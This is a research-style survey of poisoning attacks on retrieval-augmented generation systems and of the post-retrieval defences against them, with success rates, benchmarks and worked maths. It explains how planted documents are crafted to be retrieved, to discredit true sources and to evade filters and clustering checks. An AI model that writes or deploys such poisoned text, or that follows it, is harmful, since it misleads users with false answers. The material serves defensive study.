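# Checks on retrieved text in retrieval-augmented generation, and how attackers adapt to them

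## How retrieved text is poisoned and checked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads retrieved documents before answering a question. A language model's knowledge is limited to its training data, and it sometimes states false things fluently. Fetching documents when a question is asked helps with both problems. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work at Facebook's AI research group in 2020. Search engines that write an answer above the links now use RAG, as do many company chatbots.

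The process has few steps. A user asks a question. A retriever, which is the search component, turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers that places a text by its meaning) and compares it with stored vectors for every text in a database. It keeps the k most similar texts, and in the usual experiments k is 5 or 10. These k documents, the retrieved set, go to the language model together with the question and an instruction to answer from them. Then the model writes its answer. In symbols, for a question q and a database D:

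R(q) = the k texts T in D with the largest Sim(f(q), g(T))

answer = LLM(q, R(q))

Here f encodes questions as vectors, g encodes texts as vectors, and Sim is a similarity measure, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Neither of those two lines checks whether a text is true. The similarity score tracks what a text is about, so a false text on the right topic can score as well as a true one, or better, since its writer can tailor it to the question. Anyone who can add text to the database therefore has some influence over the answer, and for a database built from Wikipedia or the open web, that includes anyone who can edit an article or put up a page. A poisoned document is one that an attacker plants so that the retriever fetches it for a chosen question and it leads the model to a chosen wrong answer. A post-retrieval defence is a check or procedure that acts on the retrieved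 set, either before the model answers or while it does.

### The two jobs of a poisoned document

A poisoned document must be among the k documents retrieved, and it must then change the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions with answers in Wikipedia, texts that matched the question but asserted nothing filled the whole retrieved set, yet produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. Fluent false texts, written without regard to retrieval, filled about half of the retrieved set and succeeded on 69%. Texts that met both conditions succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the fluent false texts were retrieved anyway and succeeded every time, so attackers sometimes don't need to tailor their texts for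 retrieval.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tests how altered passages affect a model's answers once they have been retrieved. Fasolino left retrieval unchanged and made simple edits to the retrieved passages, such as swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The system fetched three passages per question. Among questions the model had answered correctly from clean passages, it answered incorrectly or declined to answer 0.4% of the time with no passage altered, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Declining became more common as more passages were false. The test used one small model and 37 distinct questions, so the exact percentages should not be given much weight.

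One of Fasolino's controls is more informative than the main result. The same model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no documents. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every question, because its instructions were to answer only from the context. It did not use its parametric knowledge (what a model can answer from its trained weights, without documents). So in a system like this, a document often doesn't have to overcome what the model already knows, because the model has been instructed to rely on the document.

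### PoisonedRAG, the standard attack

*PoisonedRAG* dates from February 2024, and Zou and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The models in its experiments (GPT-4, PaLM 2, LLaMA-2) are several generations old, but nearly everyone still tests against its attack. Most of the 21 published evaluations of defences that Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* use its texts or texts modelled on them.

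Zou and colleagues study an attacker who cannot read the database or query the language model and, in the harder of two settings, also knows nothing about the retriever. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then plants five documents in a database of about 2.7 million texts. On Natural Questions with PaLM 2, they measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%, meaning the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

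The 97% figure should be read with care because the attacker planted five documents and the retriever fetched five. Planted documents made up 96% of what it fetched, so the model usually saw only planted documents, and comparing them with one another could hardly have helped. Several later defences assume instead that fewer than half of the fetched documents come from the attacker.

The same attack succeeds less often when a smaller share of the retrieved text is poisoned. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, put one poisoned document among ten and found an ASR between 32% and 61% on three small open models with no defence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured an ASR of 62% on Natural Questions, which fell to 11% when they added more texts with the correct answer to the database. The extra texts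 crowded out some of the poisoned ones and presumably contradicted the rest. An ASR of 10% with a defence can therefore be a large improvement or almost none, depending on the ASR without it.

### False content and injected instructions

*PoisonedRAG* plants text that states a false fact in the way an encyclopedia or a news item would state a true one. Prompt injection, by contrast, places instructions to the model in a document. These instructions look odd in the middle of a reference article, and Zou and colleagues point to earlier work that detects them reliably with few false alarms. A false claim is harder for a defender to spot because it looks like any other claim.

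It is not clear whether injected instructions or false content works better. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues got a 62% success rate with injected instructions and 97% with false content. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on the same dataset when the attacker had full access to the retriever, with 97% for injected instructions and 64% for false content. The experiments differ in several ways, including how the texts were fetched and how a judge scored the answers, so neither ordering should be taken as general. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes both attacks as "prompt injection", so comparing success rates across papers requires checking what the planted text does.

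### What the experiments count

ASR needs to be reported with accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly, because a system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero but is useless. Accuracy is worth measuring both with and without an attack. ASR and accuracy under attack need not add up to 100%, since a system can also decline to answer or give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted.

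Researchers also have to decide whether a reply counts as giving the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues searched each reply for the target answer as a string, which would also count replies that mention the wrong answer but reject it. They checked a sample of settings by hand, and the results were mostly within about five points of those from string matching. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the replies.

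A defence that removes documents is also measured by its false positive rate, the share of honest documents it removes, and its false negative rate, or miss rate, the share of poisoned documents it lets through. False positives are easy to neglect because they have little effect on the results of an attack experiment. In ordinary use, however, most of the documents a filter removes are honest, because nearly all questions have no attacker behind them. With ten documents per question, a false positive rate of 10% removes one honest document per question on average. Kumar and Sahaym re-ran a range of published filters, plus one of their own, and found false positive rates from 0.3% to 42%. Of the 21 evaluations in their survey, 12 gave no false positive rate at the setting that would be deployed.

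### Three families of defence

Quan and colleagues (August 2026) sort post-retrieval defences into three families. Instruction-based methods, such as InstructRAG, prompt the model to be wary of its documents or to reason about them before answering. Knowledge-based methods, such as Astute RAG and TrustRAG, compare the documents with the model's parametric knowledge. Consistency-based methods compare the documents with each other and discount whatever is inconsistent with the rest.

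Each family of checks has a weakness. Asking the model to be wary relies on the same judgement that a plausible document can mislead. Comparing documents with the model's parametric knowledge doesn't help on questions where the model has none, and a poisoned document can also agree with something the model already gets wrong. An attacker can defeat consistency checks by planting several documents that support one another.

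The sorting is loose. Quan and colleagues put RobustRAG among the instruction-based methods, although it answers from each document separately and counts votes, and does not rely on telling the model to be sceptical. TrustRAG is classed as knowledge-based but begins by clustering the documents by similarity. Newer checks that use a model's attention or hidden states do not fit any of the three families. Other writers classify defences differently. Zhang and colleagues separate those that improve the process from those that detect poison, with a hybrid class for the rest, and *DenialRAG* (2026) classifies them by the stage at which they act. The three-family sorting is still useful in practice because it shows which signal each defence relies on, and therefore what an attacker has to counterfeit.

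### What it means to imitate a check

Quan and colleagues claim that all three kinds of signal "can be imitated or optimized against by adaptive attackers", meaning attackers who know the defence and choose the planted text to pass it.

A check computes a score s(d) for a document d, often using the question and the rest of the retrieved set as well, and compares the score with a threshold t. Suppose that high scores are suspicious, so that d passes when s(d) < t. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes one such filter, FilterRAG, as relying on the observation that poisoned passages tend to overlap too heavily with the question. To imitate the check, the attacker looks for a text that the retriever will fetch, that moves the model to the wrong answer, and that has s(d) < t. Some checks have no explicit score, such as a prompt that asks the model to be careful. A text passes such a check if the model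 gives the wrong answer.

The check fails if such a text exists and the attacker can find it with acceptable effort. A defender can try to leave no such text or make it harder to find. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) calls the common assumption behind filters, that a system can detect poison and remove it in time, fragile against attackers who optimise for evasion. That warning seems right, but how fragile a given filter is depends on quantities we can at least reason about.

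Take an invented filter that catches 95% of known poisoned documents. An attacker writes 50 drafts and can run the filter on them. If each draft independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. A filter that sounds strong gives way to an afternoon's work. Nor is the drafting itself expensive: Zou and colleagues needed between one and three calls to GPT-4, on average, for each text in their attack.

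The drafts are not independent, though, because the same writer or language model produces all of them, so they tend to share whatever feature the filter relies on. In the extreme case, the filter catches all 50 or misses all 50, and the chance of success stays at 5%. But the dependence helps attackers once they discover the shared feature, because they can remove it from every draft. Kumar and Sahaym removed only a single shared surface cue from the original *PoisonedRAG* texts. The retriever still fetched 93% of the texts for their questions, while the miss rate of one published filter, which they had rebuilt, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. At that rate, two independent drafts would give the attacker a 94% chance of success. The first filter layer in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) likewise failed against the mildest adaptive attacker its designers could construct. The 95% in the example therefore describes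 only the documents tested, and it can be badly wrong for the next attacker's documents.

A draft that passes the check may no longer mislead the model, because the change that lowered its score may have removed what made it work. Jin and colleagues found this kind of trade-off, although their method cleans the database in advance and is not a post-retrieval defence. It looks for groups of suspiciously similar documents, so an attacker can avoid it by planting fewer documents or making them less alike. Some of the attackers they tested largely avoided it, but their attack success rate (ASR) fell. In the invented example, suppose that only one passing draft in five still produces the wrong answer. Each draft then has a 1% chance of both passing and producing the wrong answer, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent drafts does so is about 40% instead of 92%. The size of this trade-off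 has to be measured for each check, and it can't be inferred from a high catch rate on old documents.

### Four levels of attacker

The attacker in the 50-draft example could run the filter, but not every attacker can. Results for a defence mean little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker it was tested against. Zhang and colleagues tabulate what the attackers in their benchmark know about the database, the retriever, the language model and the targeted question, but the table has no column for the defence. It helps to distinguish four levels of access to the defence.

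An attacker may not know about the defence and may write poisoned documents for an ordinary RAG system. Running *PoisonedRAG* unchanged against a new filter measures how well the filter works against attackers who are not trying to evade it.

An attacker who knows the design has read the paper describing the check. They know which signal the check uses and can guess what sort of text would pass, but they cannot test their guesses. Security researchers usually assume attackers know at least this much, following Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret. The strongest attacker in Quan and colleagues' tests is of this kind, knowing the whole procedure but having no access to the surrogate encoder, a separate model whose internal state the defence uses to judge documents.

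An attacker who can run a copy of the check can score drafts in private until one passes and plant only that one, as in the example, instead of guessing what will pass. This is realistic wherever a defence uses public code and public models. The copy may still be inexact, because a deployed filter often takes its threshold from the defender's own clean documents. If the check compares documents with each other, the score also depends on the rest of the retrieved set, which the attacker may not be able to predict.

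Finally, an attacker may be able to query the deployed system. Kumar and Sahaym model a user who asks questions and learns whether a given document reached the language model. Each trial is riskier than one on a private copy, because the document must first go into the live database, where somebody may notice it. But the attacker learns about the real threshold and the real neighbouring documents. This level of access does not always include the others, since a person can query a system without knowing its design. Kumar and Sahaym's attacker knows the design and also gets the feedback from queries, and 97.7% of that attacker's poisoned documents got past their own detector. This figure is the detector's miss rate, not an ASR, because it counts documents that got through rather than wrong answers.

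## InstructRAG: telling the model to be sceptical

The simplest post-retrieval defence keeps every retrieved document and has the answering model examine them before it answers. InstructRAG works this way, although Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) designed it to handle noisy retrieval rather than attacks. Retrievers often return documents that are off topic or contain accidental mistakes. An ordinary RAG system passes them all to the model and returns only an answer, so nobody can see which documents the model relied on. Wei and colleagues wanted the model to sort the documents in writing first.

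### How InstructRAG works

The method starts from a collection of questions with known answers. For each question q with correct answer a, the retriever fetches a set of documents D, and a language model M receives all three. It has to identify the useful documents and explain how their contents lead to the answer. This explanation is the rationale, r. If none of the documents fits the answer, the model explains the answer from its own knowledge instead. When the system is later in use, the model has to write the rationale without being given the answer:

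preparation: r = M(q, a, D)

use: r = M(q, D), with the answer at the end of r

As a sanity check, Wei and colleagues searched the prepared rationales for the correct answer. The answer appeared in 98% of rationales when at least one document contained it, and in 89% overall.

The rationales can then serve as examples or as training data. As examples, two sample questions with their rationales go in the prompt, and the model follows the pattern for the new question. As training data, they are used for fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to maximise the average of log p(r | q, D), the log-probability of the prepared rationale r given the question q and its documents D. By default the same model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, writes the rationales and is trained on them, so nobody has to write explanations by hand.

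Two earlier methods closely resemble InstructRAG. *Self-RAG* (2023) trains a model to produce special tokens that mark whether it should retrieve anything, whether a passage is relevant and whether the passage supports what the model has written. In *Chain-of-Note* (2023), the model writes a short note on each document's relevance before it answers, and replies "unknown" if neither the documents nor its own knowledge is enough to answer the question.

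### What the original tests measured

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B answered 46.6% of questions correctly with no documents, 56.8% with documents and a plain prompt, and 62.1% with InstructRAG's examples in the prompt. It reached 56.6% when fine-tuned on answers alone and 65.7% when fine-tuned on rationales. Across five datasets, Wei and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 8.3% over the best competing method.

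Some of that gain probably comes from the scoring. A reply counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this favours long replies, and rationales are long. When GPT-4o judged the replies instead, the lead on Natural Questions shrank from 5.3 points to 3.1 for the prompted version and from 9.1 to 4.6 for the fine-tuned one.

One of the control experiments in InstructRAG matters more for security. The model wrote its practice rationales without seeing any documents, explaining each answer from memory. On PopQA, a set of simple questions about named people and things, the prompted version then scored 64.1% instead of 64.2%, and the fine-tuned version 64.5% instead of 66.2%. Much of the benefit seems to come from getting the model to explain itself, and rather little from showing it how to weigh documents.

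None of these tests included an attacker. InstructRAG prompts the model to identify which documents are useful, which is a good way to find noisy documents because they usually don't answer the question, but a poisoned document does answer it. In a database built from Wikipedia, a passage that answers a question directly is usually right, so fine-tuning on such data may well train the model to rely on the kind of passage an attacker would write. The DenialRAG experiment, covered in a later section, tests InstructRAG on newer models with a planted document.

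### Warning the model and scanning the documents

Adding a warning to the answering model's prompt is easily confused with scanning documents for prompt injection. With the warning, every document still reaches the model. The scan runs before the model answers and removes any document that contains embedded instructions, but it doesn't check whether a document's claims are true.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested both. (The previous section's poisoning benchmark, by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, is a different paper.) Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one document per question, and the retriever fetches five in total. The planted document can't outnumber the genuine ones, so it discredits them, exploiting the fact that language models tend to favour information that looks recent. The attack has two variants, AS and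 AK. In AK, a language model has rewritten the text into a more connected claim. The tests also include explicit prompt injection for comparison. Each dataset supplied 100 questions. MS-MARCO, the only dataset not yet introduced, consists of questions that people typed into Bing.

The warning, called instructional prevention, comes from research on prompt injection. It tells the model to ignore any instructions that follow, but it doesn't tell the model to doubt facts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo as the answering model because it follows instructions well, which should help the defence. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without and with the warning.

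| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompt injection | 78% → 63% | 93% → 78% | 77% → 57% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 94% → 94% | 97% → 98% | 94% → 93% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 93% → 92% | 94% → 95% | 92% → 89% |

The warning failed to stop more than half of the attempts even for the attack it was designed to counter, and it made almost no difference against false content.

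For the scan, known as LLM-based detection, GPT-4o-mini read each retrieved document and decided whether it contained explicit instructions. The system dropped the flagged documents, and GPT-4o-mini answered from the rest. The next table gives the ASR without and with the scan, and the share of poisoned documents the scan caught.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
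| Explicit prompt injection | 85% → 6% (95% caught) | 95% → 5% (96% caught) | 87% → 6% (83% caught) |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 94% (10% caught) | 98% → 97% (0% caught) | 92% → 92% (0% caught) |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 92% (10% caught) | 97% → 98% (0% caught) | 96% → 97% (0% caught) |

The scan is a good defence against prompt injection but nearly useless against false content. The detector's task was to find instructions, and the CorruptRAG texts contain none, only claims about what is true and which sources are out of date.

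The scan's false positive rate is harder to determine from these tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that it passed 99% of honest documents in the prompt injection runs but only about 80% in the CorruptRAG runs, although the honest documents should be nearly the same in both. A detector that flags nothing in a set of four honest documents and one poisoned one classifies 80% of them correctly, so the lower figure may be overall accuracy, mislabelled as the share of honest documents passed.

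### A warning that also covers the facts

A fairer test of scepticism would ask the model to question what the documents claim. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test. The attacker doesn't know the user's exact question, the retriever or the answering model, and plants a single document that reads like a genuine article on the subject. The defence tests used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages from the research literature. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, with a warning to look for logical inconsistencies in the retrieved documents and to disregard any commands in them.

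The reported success rate fell from 78.3% to 73.1%. These percentages cover only the 757 of 1,000 questions for which the retriever fetched the planted document. As a share of all targeted questions, the definition of ASR used so far, the rate fell from 59.3% to 55.3%. On the same basis, it fell from 39.2% to 38.7% for texts in the style of *PoisonedRAG* and from 23.2% to 20.6% for explicit prompt injection. Chen and colleagues attribute the small effect to the coherence of their documents, which contain no obvious anomaly for the model to detect.

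They also tried GPT-4o mini as a detector that had to separate poisoned documents from benign ones, a wider task than finding instructions. It raised no false alarms and caught every document made of garbled, machine-optimised text. But it caught only 27.6% of the prompt injections, 2.6% of the MIRAGE documents and 1.1% of the *PoisonedRAG* ones. Widening the task did not help with fluent false content, at least with this small model.

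Neither group measured how its warning affects accuracy when there is no attack. Such a warning could make the model decline more questions or ignore good documents, and the published figures would not show this.

### Why a plausible document passes

Suppose a user asks when a town's railway station opened. Four of the five retrieved documents describe the town without giving a date, and the fifth, which an attacker planted, gives a false one, 1931. In a careful rationale, the model would note that only the fifth document gives the opening year and conclude that the answer is 1931. It would follow InstructRAG's instructions fully and still be wrong. If one of the other documents gives the true year, the model has to choose between them, but the attacker can include a reason to choose the false year in the planted text, as in CorruptRAG, and the model can then repeat that reason in its rationale.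 A document may even mislead without stating anything false, a problem that belongs with the checks that compare documents with each other.

The difficulty is that the model's main evidence about a document is the document itself, and the attacker wrote it. Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Let "looks" stand for everything that makes a text seem reliable, such as its tone, detail and consistency:

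odds(true | looks) = odds(true) × P(looks | true) / P(looks | false)

When errors are accidental, the fraction on the right can be informative. If 80% of correct documents look reliable and only 20% of mistaken ones do, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so looking reliable multiplies the odds that a document is correct by 4. But an attacker who knows what looks reliable can make every poisoned document look that way. The fraction for those documents is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, so their appearance is almost no help to the model in judging whether they are correct.

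A warning in the prompt changes how sure the model has to be before it relies on a document, but it doesn't change this fraction. In the terms of the previous section, it moves the threshold t but not the score s(d). If poisoned and honest documents have similar scores, a stricter threshold rejects both at similar rates, and the system loses good answers along with bad ones.

An attacker also needs little knowledge to exploit this. They mostly have to write an article that would convince a sceptical reader, without the guessing needed to get past a filter with a hidden threshold. The MIRAGE attacker never saw the warning or adapted the attack to it.

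### What a stronger model could add

One reply is that a better model is a better judge. It may notice an implausible date or a claim that doesn't follow. It also has the other documents and its own parametric knowledge, which the attacker does not control. In the formula, this evidence determines odds(true) and can outweigh a document that merely looks right.

There is some support for the first half of this reply. With a single *PoisonedRAG* text per question on Natural Questions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 69% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for the larger GPT-4o. For CorruptRAG-AS the figures were 97% and 89%. The pattern isn't consistent, since the older GPT-3.5-turbo, at 54%, did about as well as GPT-4o against the *PoisonedRAG* text. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would judge. Attackers can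 use better models too. When Chen and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents with a 120-billion-parameter model instead of a 4-billion-parameter one, the success rate on questions where the retriever fetched the document rose from 69% to 78%.

The other retrieved documents can help a great deal if they contain the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues added five correct texts per question to the database and had the retriever fetch ten documents instead of five. The ASR of *PoisonedRAG* on HotpotQA fell from 83% to 1%. The ASR of CorruptRAG-AS fell only from 98% to 74%, presumably because its text gives the model a reason to dismiss the correct texts. This is more an experiment than a usable defence, because a defender who already knew the correct answers wouldn't need the system.

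Fetching more documents is much less useful. In the MIRAGE tests, going from 5 documents to 20 diluted the planted document, which lowered the ASR from 78.3% to 62.8% on questions where the retriever fetched it. But the retriever also fetched it more often, for 951 questions in 1,000 instead of 757. The two effects cancelled out, and the ASR over all targeted questions was 59.3% with 5 documents and 59.7% with 20.

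InstructRAG makes only loose use of the model's own knowledge. Wei and colleagues show a case in which the fine-tuned model found no relevant document and answered correctly from memory. But a poisoned document is relevant, so it would not trigger that fallback. In another of their examples, about a woman's birthplace, the model concludes in its rationale that the documents place her birth in Antwerp, but then gives the answer as Norwich, which is correct. Wei and colleagues think parametric knowledge probably explains such mismatches. If so, the model's knowledge can correct for a misleading document, but only by accident, because InstructRAG has no step in which the model first writes out its own knowledge and then compares the documents with it.

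## Astute RAG and TrustRAG: comparing documents with what the model already knows

Unlike InstructRAG, Astute RAG and TrustRAG have the model write down what it knows about the question and then compare the retrieved documents with that. The comparison works well when the model knows the answer. But people use retrieval largely because the model often doesn't, and most of the problems with these two defences come from this lack of knowledge.

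### Astute RAG's three steps

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) designed *Astute RAG* to make RAG cope with poor search results, and did not test it against an attacker. The method only requires sending text to a model and reading the reply, so it also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

Before seeing any documents, the model writes a passage about the question from memory. It may write nothing if it has no reliable information. With a limit of one passage per question, it wrote nothing for about 31% of questions.

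The system then puts this passage in one list with the retrieved documents and labels each item as memory or retrieval. The model sorts the list into groups that agree with one another, notes where the groups conflict and sets aside whatever is irrelevant. Finally, it proposes one answer for each group and picks the most reliable, taking into account where the information came from, how many items support it and how thorough they are. In the notation used earlier, with I for the passage from memory:

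I = LLM(q)

answer = LLM(q, R(q) and I, each with its source label)

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model wrongly wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi, and one retrieved page seemed to agree. Four other pages named Jason Lee. The model put these into two groups, set the remaining five pages aside as irrelevant, and chose Jason Lee. The method can therefore let retrieved documents correct the model's memory.

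The main results come from 2024 models and are now history. Wang and colleagues took about 1,000 questions from four datasets and fetched ten web pages for each with Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly with no documents, 55.5% with ordinary RAG and 61.7% with Astute RAG. Documents hardly helped on average because they corrected the model about as often as they misled it. On 19.2% of the questions, exactly one of the two answers (with or without documents) was right. Memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the documents in 52.6%. Astute RAG picked the right side in about 80% of them, which accounts for most of its gain over ordinary RAG:

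19.2 × (0.80 − 0.526) ≈ 5.3 of the 6.2 points

Labelling the sources contributed little. Without the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

### TrustRAG's two stages

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to defend against attackers, including those who plant several documents for one question. An attacker usually generates these documents in one batch with the same language model, so they resemble each other more than genuine documents do.

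TrustRAG's first stage checks for this resemblance. It turns each retrieved document into a vector and splits the vectors into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns every item to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats. TrustRAG drops a cluster whose documents are unusually similar, unless they share little wording. The exception is needed because K-means always returns two clusters, even if every document is honest, and with a single poisoned document the suspect cluster may consist mostly of honest ones. TrustRAG measures shared wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. Two poisoned documents typically share much more wording than a poisoned and an honest one.

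TrustRAG's second stage closely follows Astute RAG. The model writes a passage from memory, combines it with the remaining documents while discarding what looks malicious or irrelevant, and then decides whether to answer from its own knowledge or from the documents.

These results also come from 2024 models. The table shows accuracy and ASR for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with five retrieved documents and *PoisonedRAG* texts. Without retrieved documents, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly.

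| System | No poison: accuracy | One of five poisoned: accuracy / ASR | All five poisoned: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71% | 26% / 73% | 2% / 98% |
| Astute RAG | 75% | 77% / 11% | 61% / 29% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 65% | 43% / 50% | 67% / 6% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% | 82% / 9% | 83% / 2% |

Clustering, the first stage, did little on its own against a single poisoned document, a case Zhou and colleagues designed the second stage to handle. On GPT-4o, attacks with one poisoned document had an ASR of 39% with ordinary RAG, 35% with clustering alone and 4% with both stages.

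The 83% accuracy in the last column, which looks like TrustRAG's best result, has to come from the model's memory, because all five documents are poisoned and none of them can supply the right answer. The test therefore shows that TrustRAG can fall back on memory for questions the model could mostly answer anyway, but it provides little evidence about questions the model couldn't answer.

### Whether poisoned documents really cluster

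TrustRAG's premise that poisoned documents cluster together usually holds for attacks that don't try to avoid clustering. *GuardRAG* (2026) covers 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. In 862 of them, a clustering algorithm different from TrustRAG's put all the poisoned documents into one cluster.

Zhou and colleagues also tried poisoned documents that varied in meaning, reasoning and style. With Mistral Nemo 12B on Natural Questions, the ASR stayed between 1% and 9%. But they report this test only for the two stages together, so the low ASR may mean that the clustering still worked or that the second stage caught what the clustering missed. They produced the variety by prompting a language model, which is a weaker attack than searching for documents that the clustering will separate.

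*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that mixes true material with the false claim and alters the wording so that the planted documents lie far apart as vectors. The altered passages read strangely, and a person would probably notice, but TrustRAG doesn't test for that. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) against TrustRAG was 8.2% for PoisonedRAG and 29.1% for CamoDocs. Most of the increase came from spreading the documents out, since the attack reached only 11.5% without that step. With newer commercial models, the ASR rose from 5.6% to 23.9% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 3.7% to 8.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase was much smaller on Natural Questions, from 6.1% to 9.1% with Llama. TrustRAG still stopped most attempts in all of these tests, and it did better against CamoDocs than the other six defences tested in the paper.

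### SeCon-RAG

Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed *SeCon-RAG* to discard fewer useful documents than TrustRAG does. A language model extracts the entities in each document, the relations between them and the document's apparent purpose. A second filter compares these with the same information from ten documents per dataset that a person has checked. SeCon-RAG removes a document only if both the clustering and this filter flag it. Before answering, the model checks each remaining document against the question, the other documents and its own knowledge.

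With Mistral 12B on Natural Questions and 20% poisoning, SeCon-RAG had an accuracy of 74.5% and an ASR of 10.2%, compared with 66.4% and 13.6% for TrustRAG. But with Llama on HotpotQA and full poisoning, its ASR was 10.9%, compared with 3.0% for TrustRAG. The final check mattered more than the filters. On HotpotQA with full poisoning, removing the filters raised the ASR from 8% to 25%, while removing the final check raised it to 56%. (Si and colleagues report an accuracy of 68% without the final check, so some replies must have counted as both correct and successful attacks.) SeCon-RAG therefore still depends heavily on the model's knowledge, and it requires several extra model calls and hand-checked documents.

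### Retrieval is there to correct the model

Suppose a model learned in training that Ana Ruiz runs a certain company, and a retrieved document says that Ben Cole replaced her last month. If the report is true, it is the kind of correction RAG exists to provide, but an attacker could write the same text when it is false. Either way, the document conflicts with the model's memory, so the conflict alone doesn't show whether the report is true.

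A system can fail in either direction here. *HealthContradict* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting medical evidence, defines a measure for each:

over-reliance on memory = P(wrong with a correct document | wrong with no document)

vulnerability to misleading text = P(wrong with a false document | right with no document)

A system that always answers from the model's memory has no vulnerability to misleading text. But its over-reliance is 100%, because it never uses a document to correct a mistake, which makes retrieval pointless.

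A worked example shows how much depends on the setting. Suppose that the model's memory is right on 80% of questions and the documents on 95%, independently of each other. Then suppose that an attacker poisons the documents for certain questions, so that on those questions the documents are right only half the time. Out of 100 questions of each kind:

| | No attack | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|
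| Memory and documents both right | 76 | 40 |
| Only the documents right | 19 | 10 |
| Only memory right | 4 | 40 |
| Neither right | 1 | 10 |

Compared with following the documents, siding with memory in every conflict loses 19 correct answers and saves 4 when there is no attack. Accuracy drops from 95% to 80%. On targeted questions, the same rule loses 10 and saves 40, and accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. In general, if memory is right with probability m and the documents with probability d, siding with memory changes accuracy by

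m(1 − d) − d(1 − m) = m − d

so it pays only when memory is more reliable than the documents. Whether it is depends on whether there is an attack, and that is what the check was supposed to find out.

A defender could choose a rule according to how common attacks are. If a share p of all questions is targeted, the documents are right with probability 0.95 − 0.45p, which falls below memory's 80% only when p is more than a third. Most systems are likely to face far less poisoning than that. A defender who values an answer saved from an attacker as much as ten ordinary correct answers would switch to memory when p reaches about 5%. That is still a high rate of attack, and ordinary users would lose 15 correct answers in every 100.

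The case for Astute RAG is that it doesn't follow a fixed rule. If it picked the right side in 80% of conflicts in the example, accuracy would be 76 + 0.8 × 23 = 94.4% with no attack and 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80% on targeted questions. That is almost as good as knowing in advance whether there is an attack. But Wang and colleagues measured the 80% on ordinary web pages, whose mistakes are accidental. An attacker writes the document to be chosen over what the model already knows, so Astute RAG could pick the right side much less often on targeted questions.

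### How often models side with the document

Whether such a comparison can work depends partly on how strongly a model holds to what it knows. Older results varied widely. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models override their own knowledge with retrieved text about 60% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the document 96% of the time. He attributes the difference to the quality of the false text. The earlier experimenters swapped a name in a genuine passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while the later ones used fluent passages written for the purpose, as an attacker would.

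Jeripity Venkata then ran his own test on 450 questions about people and creative works. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These figures are near the upper limit of how often models follow false text, because the models may not have known the answers to some obscure questions and nothing in the prompt suggested that the sentence might be false.

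He also had the models state their own answer before showing them the contradicting sentence, much as Astute RAG does. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Models were less likely to follow it when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 84.6% of the obscure facts and 53.8% of the famous ones. Stating an answer first helps somewhat, but on its own it doesn't stop models from following the document most of the time. These results come from one independent researcher's preprint, and Astute RAG also labels the sources and asks the model to compare them explicitly.

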